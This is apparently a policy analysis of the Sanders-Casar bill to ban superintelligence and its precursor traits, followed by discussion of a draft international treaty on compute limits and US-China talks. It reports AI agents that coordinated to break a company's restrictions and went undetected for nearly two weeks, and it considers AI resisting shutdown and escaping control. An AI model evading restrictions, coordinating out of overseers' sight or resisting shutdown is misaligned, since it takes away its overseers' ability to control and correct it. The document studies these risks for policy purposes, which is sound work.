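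Whether an AI system counts as self-modifying depends on what counts as a function. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and a chatbot has no means of changing them. But an agent can often rewrite its own instructions or build itself new tools, and one with access to the right computers could run further training. Self-modification could be read strictly, to cover only changes to the weights, or loosely enough to include ordinary programming assistants.

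There is less evidence about AI systems subverting shutdown. The closest case in the sponsors' announcement involves more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Their evasion is worrying, but the announcement does not mention any agent resisting an attempt to turn it off.

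As for weapons, Anthropic itself said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. The leading models therefore have the hacking trait, the deception trait on a literal reading, and probably at least one more, and the bill requires only one. Schlangen's charge that the bill would outlaw AI that companies have already built is correct for frontier models, unless a court reads the traits much more narrowly than their wording suggests. The bill would not outlaw AI in general, because a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays has none of these abilities.

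### Whether the sponsors intend this

Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their 23 September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' own list of forbidden traits. Politicians describe dangers in a press release more loosely than they would define a crime in a statute, but it would be odd for them to warn that models already have these abilities and then expect the ban not to cover those models.

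The sponsors probably want the law to reach current frontier models. An adviser who helped draft the bill said its aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and Casar's phrase "immediately halt" suggests he thinks there is already something to halt. But the sponsors don't seem to want to abolish chatbots. Casar spoke enthusiastically about "medical breakthroughs" on the day he introduced the bill. The sponsors also distinguish between superintelligence and dangerous capabilities. The department would have superintelligence destroyed, but it would have dangerous capabilities removed, apparently so that a company could keep the rest of its model.

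If so, the law would have to give companies time to do it. Otherwise, a company that had a forbidden model when the law took effect would be committing a crime while it tried to comply. A grace period, during which a company could keep an existing model under the department's supervision, would answer much of Schlangen's objection. It would not answer all of it, because nobody knows how to remove some of these abilities without ruining the model.

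### What the weapons trait would add

The weapons trait would apply to a model far short of superintelligence, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's models on sale. Unlike SB 53, the Act would forbid a dangerous model even if the company had fully followed its own safety framework.

The trait also concerns what the model can do, not only how someone uses it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* described a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, but federal law already punishes people who knowingly make such weapons, whether or not they use AI. The gap in existing law concerns developers, and a rule against building or keeping a model that can help make these weapons would fill it before anyone was hurt.

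How well the trait fills the gap depends on the word "design". Most of the evidence on weapons uplift concerns novices who want to make a known weapon, and a known pathogen needs no designing. Novices need help acquiring materials, planning the work and working out why experiments fail. If a court took "design" literally, the trait could exclude models that help novices, the people most safeguards try to stop, and apply mainly to models that help experts create something new. Anthropic has said that its models meaningfully help with known weapons but fall short of its threshold for new ones. A bill meant to cover both would do better to refer to developing, producing and acquiring weapons as well as designing them.

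By contrast, specialised software for designing proteins or genomes could clearly fit the trait, because the trait describes an ability, not a type or size of model. The sponsors said that AI can now create "never-before-seen viruses". Vaccine researchers also use this kind of design software.

Roll Call's description of the trait does not mention radiological weapons, the only kind for which Amazon's trial found material uplift.

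It is also unclear how much uplift is too much. Almost any competent model gives a would-be chemist a little more help than a library, so a rule against all uplift would ban models that explain secondary-school chemistry clearly. The trials cannot easily supply a threshold. The Active Site laboratory trial could not rule out either a doubling or a halving of a novice's chance of success. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model had the ability, and the defence could call the researchers who ran that trial to testify about the uncertainty in their results.

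Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in 2025 and applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. A regulator that approves models can also be cautious by refusing permission until the company has made its case, but a criminal court has to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. The bill's approval process may therefore do more to prevent weapons uplift than the prison sentence attached to the trait.

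### Whether safeguards would satisfy the rule

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Under the bill, someone would have to decide whether Fable has the weapons trait. If the "system" is everything between the user and the answer, including the classifiers, Fable might pass while Mythos failed, but if it is only the model, both would fail.

The available wording supports the stricter answer. The trait about AI research begins with "the capacity to", and a model still has a capacity when a filter stops people from using it. The bill forbids possession, which would make little sense if the problem were only what customers could get the model to do. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities. Their earlier definition of superintelligence included systems that someone could "easily" modify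 to reach that level, so they had evidently considered that people might remove protections.

There is a good argument for requiring that a model lack the ability. Someone who steals or jailbreaks a model can get around its safeguards, but cannot use an ability it never had until someone supplies the missing information.

But removal works badly for several of these traits. Filtering the training data worked well against biological threats in small models, but much less well when Anthropic tried it on weapons of mass destruction in general. Biology is also the easy case, since a developer can at least identify the documents to leave out. A model needs almost the same skill to find and repair a flaw in a bank's software as a thief needs to exploit it. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, so a model that could not help with it would probably be bad at much of what businesses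 pay for.

The department could approve models that have a trait but also have strong safeguards, as a regulator may let a factory keep a poisonous chemical in a suitable tank. This would fit the system of plans and approvals, but Congress would have to write an exception into a flat prohibition on possession. The exception would matter more than the rule, because every frontier developer would apply for it.

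### Vague terms and reckless developers

The phrase "could lead to" is the weakest part of the definition, because better reasoning, a longer memory or a cheaper chip could all lead to superintelligence. The phrase causes little trouble if the six traits are the whole list, but if they are only examples, a developer could not know which improvements were legal. Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, although preventing it was a main purpose of the bill.

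Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association and favours business-friendly AI laws, considers the penalties poorly defined and probably unconstitutional, according to TRT Haber. American courts strike down criminal laws that fail to give people fair notice of what is forbidden. But they accept some vagueness, particularly when a law requires that the defendant knew what he was doing. In the case of Christopher Arthur, this requirement kept the law on teaching people to make weapons narrow enough to be upheld.

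The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as knowing ones. In American law, a person is generally reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably ignore it. An engineer who saw early signs that a model could break into other companies' computers and kept training it could be reckless without wanting such a model. Schlangen objects to this with good reason, since twenty years is a severe punishment for misjudging how a court will interpret a term as loose as "deceive humans."

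The sponsors could answer that a law limited to deliberate violations would accomplish very little. A disaster is more likely to come from people who knew the risk and went ahead because a competitor was close behind than from people who intended to lose control of their models. A recklessness standard also makes it harder to escape liability by avoiding the facts. For example, a developer whose last model had broken into another company would have trouble claiming that it was unaware of the risk if it refused to test its next model for hacking.

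The bill's recklessness standard and its loose definitions are worse in combination. Recklessness is a workable standard when the danger is clearly defined, and loose definitions do less damage when the only penalty is that an official denies approval. The bill could keep the prison terms for superintelligence and for violating a direct order from the department, and handle the precursor traits through the approval process alone.

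Max also argued that some company executives could say they had already crossed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. Brockman's remark about Astra shows how easily that could happen under the September summary. The later definition of superintelligence weakens this argument, but the precursor traits restore most of its force.

### A department under the president

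The new department would decide which companies could release a model and whether some of them had committed a crime, and it could seek a company's dissolution. The president could fire the cabinet secretary in charge of it at any time. If Congress passed the bill during Trump's term, he would choose the first secretary. Trump, who now calls AI in general "superintelligence", told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". His administration has also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and used export controls to make it withdraw two models. The new department would give a president much more to threaten AI companies with.

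So the department might be too lenient, or too harsh on companies the president dislikes, or both. The advisory board would be little protection, since the secretary could ignore it. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any policy on AI research should avoid creating a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse. An independent commission whose members served fixed terms would guard against misuse better than a cabinet department, though presidents influence commissions too.

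Officials already have considerable power over AI companies without such a law, and the administration keeps its rules for reviewing models secret. That is a reason to want a statute, though not necessarily one with so severe a penalty.

### The cost in lost innovation

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026) on the day of the announcement. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He thought banning such a promising technology made no sense when politicians were worried about affordability.

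Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". The comparison assumes that AI development is heading for disaster, which many of his opponents dispute. Casar's answer is more useful. He says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and medical researchers could presumably keep using the ones it permits.

The benefits lost would depend on which part of the bill one considers. A one-year pause would delay whatever the next generation of models would have achieved, but people could still use the present ones. The precursor rule could take away abilities that people rely on now. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling about every seven and five months respectively. Removing the hacking trait from models would take a tool away from people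 who repair software as well as from those who attack it, and attackers abroad could keep their models. Castro treats the precursor rule and the ban on superintelligence as the same, but his objection is therefore stronger against the precursor rule.

Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement.

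### Support from AI company employees, and partial support

Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. He said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself and not the company, said he thought the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

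These people took a risk by publicly supporting a bill that could dissolve their employers, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. But they are a few volunteers out of thousands of employees, so their support is little evidence of what AI researchers in general think of this bill. Scholz said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to the 2025 statement's conditional ban than to a permanent one.

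Other people who share the sponsors' fears did not endorse their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, agreed that Congress should move quickly to prevent irreversible harm, but complained that the bill overlooked other methods, such as independent bodies to verify companies' safety practices.

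Congress has several such methods to choose from. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Sanders and Casar would probably ban an AI that can resist shutdown instead of requiring that its owner be able to shut it down. Companies could comply with the Kill Switch Act today, but a shutdown order would come too late if officials learned of the danger only after the AI had escaped.

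In December, Hashim and colleagues described three more bills with a similar design: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

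For weapons, these bills would do much of what the precursor rule is meant to do. If a trial showed that a new model greatly helped novices make a biological weapon, the regulator could block its release without anyone having to argue about whether helping is the same as designing. The regulator could also approve a model with good safeguards. But these bills would let companies build superintelligence if they could persuade the regulator that it was safe, and the ban's sponsors don't want to leave that decision to a regulator.

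### The bill after the midterm elections

In September the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, as Landes reported, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if their party won. As chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, Casar has some influence over what the party does next.

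The bill still looks unlikely to pass. S. 5493 and its House counterpart, H.R. 10538, are in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats are also not united. Schiff and Trahan have written milder bills, and some Democrats may hesitate to vote for 20-year prison sentences for software offenses.

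Landes counts roughly 45 measures to restrict data centres on local ballots in the election, of which about 33 passed, and notes that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. The ballot measures were not about superintelligence, and voters who supported them do not necessarily have a view on whether Congress should ban it. Politicians may still find it easier to restrict an industry that is already unpopular.

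Presidential politics could keep the subject under discussion. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now", Sanders told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, and several possible contenders for 2028 had already announced their own plans for AI. The bill's main effect may be to make the licensing bills look moderate.

### Casar's narrower ban on self-improvement

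On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone. He said it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. He would forbid unrestrained self-improvement until people had "better control on the situation", so the skinny bill would be closer to a pause than to the larger bill's permanent ban.

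METR's estimate makes this more urgent than it seemed in September. If AI already accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, better models may speed it up further, leaving less time to notice and correct a mistake. However, the estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than deciding what is worth investigating. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The companies Congress wants to restrain therefore hold the best measurements of the process it would be legislating about.

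When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. That doesn't help much, because the relevant trait in that bill is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the meaning of that phrase is in dispute. A skinny bill would need a line that a company could recognise before crossing it. One possible line is in ControlAI's British draft, which would forbid automated AI research if the AI chooses the direction of the work and nobody approves each important stage in advance. Inspectors could check for approvals, but they would find it harder to tell whether a researcher who approved 200 stages in an afternoon had understood them.

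Fist and colleagues prefer to define in advance the level of automated research that is likely to create severe risks. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would do less damage than a ban if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. But it depends on someone setting the level correctly and on companies responding to the incentives, and Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, which the think tank considers too urgent for Congress to put off.

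Casar's hope for Republican votes has some basis. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon and other Republicans. A bill without a new department or a general pause would also give conservatives less to object to, though Trump's opposition would remain.

A bill limited to self-improvement would also leave out the weapons trait. It might slow the development of models that are better at designing weapons, but it would not address the help that existing models can give. Casar would therefore need a separate bill to meet the demand he made in his post of 10 September.

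## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence worldwide

Neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor Casar's narrower version could stop a laboratory in Shanghai from building superintelligence, although the larger bill would have officials seek an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published the fullest account of what such an agreement might contain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty and explained the reasons for each article. They want to halt development until researchers know how to control superintelligence, which could take decades, and they accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

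A little before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft goes much further into enforcement, but AI researchers wrote it, not diplomats. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that its writers are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

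### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty's main limit is 10²⁴ operations for training a new model. That is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the treaty's limit. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could train each one further by no more than 10²³ operations. If training a new model would take between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in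 writing, after checking that it used only permitted techniques. A joint technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A Chinese official could therefore veto an American company's research, and an American official could do the same in China. Few politicians in either country would want to defend that arrangement, but neither government is likely to trust the other's promises.

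Governments would also have to find and register AI chips. The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to move these chips to declared sites and list them, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

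Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But tracking will get harder as China's own supply chain grows.

To check what the chips at declared sites were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the operators' declared work. Training a model with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

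### Limits on research

A limit on computing power achieves little if developers learn to build more capable models with less of it, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier models.

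An American court might not allow this. Since 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

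Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. They reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology, a much greater threat to liberty. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. It is weaker for someone who agrees with Darrell West that AI may need decades to match the full range of human skills, because they would be accepting surveillance now for protection against a distant threat.

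### Inspections and responses to cheating

If a member suspected that another was hiding a site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", which the suspected country would have to allow within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

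The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft treaty's veto is a serious flaw in an agreement between rivals, although using it would look very suspicious. Each country would also keep its own satellites and spies, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

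A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If pressure failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or military force. They could also act against countries that had never joined.

Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, destroying a data centre to stop it being built is easy to justify. But someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably think that attacking a nuclear-armed state over a data centre is more dangerous.

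### How long it takes to reach the limit

The limits on training and on unregistered chips work together. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so one chip would need 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years, to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. Using more chips shortens the time in proportion, if combining them loses no efficiency.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations (the draft's limit) | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) |
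|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 years | 7,900 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips would therefore need about five years to break the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume the chips use less precise numbers, which makes calculation faster. Either way, the model would be expensive to produce and out of date before it was finished.

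With 1,000 chips, it would take a month. At the 2025 price, they would cost about $31 million, which any government and many companies could afford. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A determined cheat might therefore break the limit undetected.

That would be less serious than it sounds, because they deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, and the treaty's protection comes mostly from this margin. The same 1,000 hidden chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

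### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The margin would shrink as algorithms improved. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years the hidden site could do in less than 11 months what would have taken eight years. After a little over four years, a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ limit and train a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations.

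Officials could lower the limits to compensate, but not for long. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They would therefore restrict research, despite calling such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

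Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The average rate may have risen since AI began speeding up AI research. If algorithms improved twice as fast, so that the requirement fell ninefold each year, the margin between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ would last just over two years.

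A cheat could also scatter the chips across many sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 would make 1,008 chips, which together could reach the limit in about a month, or two months if communicating over the internet halved their speed. No group would be large enough to require registration on its own. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, but inspectors would have to discover the connection first. They might do so by tracking chip sales or hearing from a whistleblower, since somebody has to install and run the equipment at 63 sites.

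A limit on training also does not restrict what finished models can do. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think running existing models could substantially advance superintelligence. They warned that if models learned to automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. METR's November estimate suggests that this has begun to happen at Anthropic. A treaty signed today would therefore need stricter monitoring than the draft provides, and Scher and colleagues describe such monitoring as much harder.

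The same gap matters for weapons, because the draft would stop companies from training models that give more dangerous help with biology but would leave today's models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from running open-weight models they have already downloaded.

### The objection that a ban hands the lead to China

Opponents of a national ban argue that if the United States stops developing superintelligence, China will continue. The first country to build it could gain a permanent military and economic advantage. An American ban also might not reduce the risk of humans losing control of it. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If the United States alone stopped, Americans would still face that risk, and if they survived, the Chinese government would control the technology.

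A country in the lead also has some time to spend on safety, which it would lose if it fell behind. And a treaty might bind only the honest side. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make it difficult for an American company to cheat, but China could hide a programme inside its armed forces.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more immediate concern, AI-based attacks, which he blamed on Chinese models. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). His argument works better against the precursor rule in the Sanders and Casar bill than against a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would still let companies build defensive tools that fell short of superintelligence.

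Scher and colleagues accept much of the objection. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They disagree with the opponents mainly about whether the two governments could stop together.

One reason to think they could is that neither would gain anything by being the first to lose control. In the earlier example of two companies, both preferred to pause if they feared a catastrophe enough and could see that the other had paused. The same reasoning applies to countries, but only if their leaders believe in the danger. A president who thinks the risk is a hoax will see only the benefits of winning the race. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

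Congress could also pass a ban that would take effect only after China and other leading countries had accepted the same limits and inspectors had confirmed that they were complying. This would fully answer the objection that the United States was disarming alone. But the ban would protect nobody until it took effect, and each country could wait for the others to act first. Still, China would learn from the law what the United States was prepared to accept, and American officials could start registering chips in the meantime.

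Even an unconditional American ban might slow China somewhat. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models, and those developers would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on such copying, and it is probably not enough to base a policy on.

### China's position in 2026

Estimates of the American lead vary. Trump said in September that it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He used this as a reason not to slow down or share technology, but a lead that long also weakens the objection to a short pause, because a country a year ahead could stop for six months and still be in front. If the lead is closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025, a pause of that length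 would eliminate it.

Xi has supported international rules more than Trump has. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards, and on 19 November he urged the United States and China to coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has not proposed a limit on training or offered to admit inspectors. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead, so his speeches are weak evidence that China would accept a halt, though they are better evidence that it would be willing to talk.

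China's armed forces also want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military had tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. That doesn't require superintelligence, but generals who depend on AI may resist inspections of their computers.

The United States has some leverage because it can restrict access to advanced chips. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reported that it tightened restrictions on remote access to these chips in the week of the November summit, which experts thought closed a significant loophole for China. The draft treaty would use this leverage to encourage countries to join, because members could buy and run chips under supervision while other countries could not. But the longer the restrictions last,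 the more reason China has to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors can't see.

### What earlier weapons treaties suggest

Whether verification could work depends partly on what there is to count, which differs greatly among the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

| Treaty | What inspectors can count | Who inspects | Who cheated or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that produce them | International Atomic Energy Agency | Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret programmes; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
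| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Very little, because a small sample can multiply | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Stockpiles, factories and listed chemicals | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) | AI chips | The United States, China and a joint technical body | Not in force |

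The nuclear treaty is the most encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with some 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals, so continuous monitoring of data centres would not be a new kind of task. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what it would have been, but it did not keep the number at five. The world has survived those failures. If supporters of a ban are right, it would not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one. Scher and colleagues admit that precedents show only that countries can agree to such measures, not that the measures will succeed.

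The chemical treaty has a strong record on what countries declare. They have reported 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. Syria showed the danger of what countries don't declare. It joined under threat of American air strikes and gave up a large declared stockpile, but inspectors later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. The AI draft copies the treaty's challenge inspections as a way to find hidden sites. These have never had a real test because no country has ever requested one, even though the treaty makes them hard to block.

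The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards founded Biopreparat to develop such weapons in secret. Negotiators spent years designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspectors who want to read their training code.

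Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, no international body checks whether a laboratory is using AI to develop a pathogen. When Anthropic found scientists whose work worried it, no inspectors could visit them to learn what the work was for. Koblentz wanted that kind of evidence before drawing conclusions about the cases in Anthropic's September report. Monitoring by companies therefore matters more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, where inspectors can look for the material itself. Governments that distrust the companies could rely on them less by adding inspectors to the convention, although inspectors might struggle to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant because the two use much of the same equipment.

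Biopreparat shows that a ban does little to restrain a determined state if nobody can check compliance. Superintelligence currently resembles a nuclear weapon more than a biological one, because building it takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Better algorithms would make it more like biology, where a few skilled people can do dangerous work with common equipment in an ordinary building. Unlike a plutonium stockpile, the same set of chips becomes three times as potent every year as algorithms improve. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but also a reason to doubt that a treaty based on counting chips could last for decades.

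### Trump's rejection of global control

In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who had predicted disaster from global warming.

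António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken less than an hour earlier. He asked for a shared framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also wanted the United States and China to talk, as the superpowers had during the Cold War. A UN scientific panel had warned in a new report of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

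Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump had just rejected. The Security Council was due to discuss controls on AI the next day with some of the best-known people in the field. The two men's appeal suggests that some people inside the industry also want international rules, but it doesn't commit Anthropic or OpenAI to the MIRI draft, which would stop both from training new frontier models.

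### Talks between Trump and Xi

Two days after his speech, Trump met Xi in Washington, and the two governments reached a more modest agreement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

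The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American agent shut down a Chinese hospital and Beijing took it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's rule does not clearly cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so American officials might not learn of such a break-in in time to warn anyone.

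Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reported that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism. The agreement would also not stop a private company from building superintelligence.

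Trump's tone had softened a little by then. He still opposed "globalist" regulation at the summit, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". A shared rule that companies must report serious incidents might meet that condition, but a halt to training new frontier models would not.

### Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement

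Burnham's plan is the most ambitious one backed by a government. He announced at the UN in September that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during its G20 presidency, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). By late November he had stronger evidence that action was urgent. The AI Security Institute said in a letter, which he read to MPs, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

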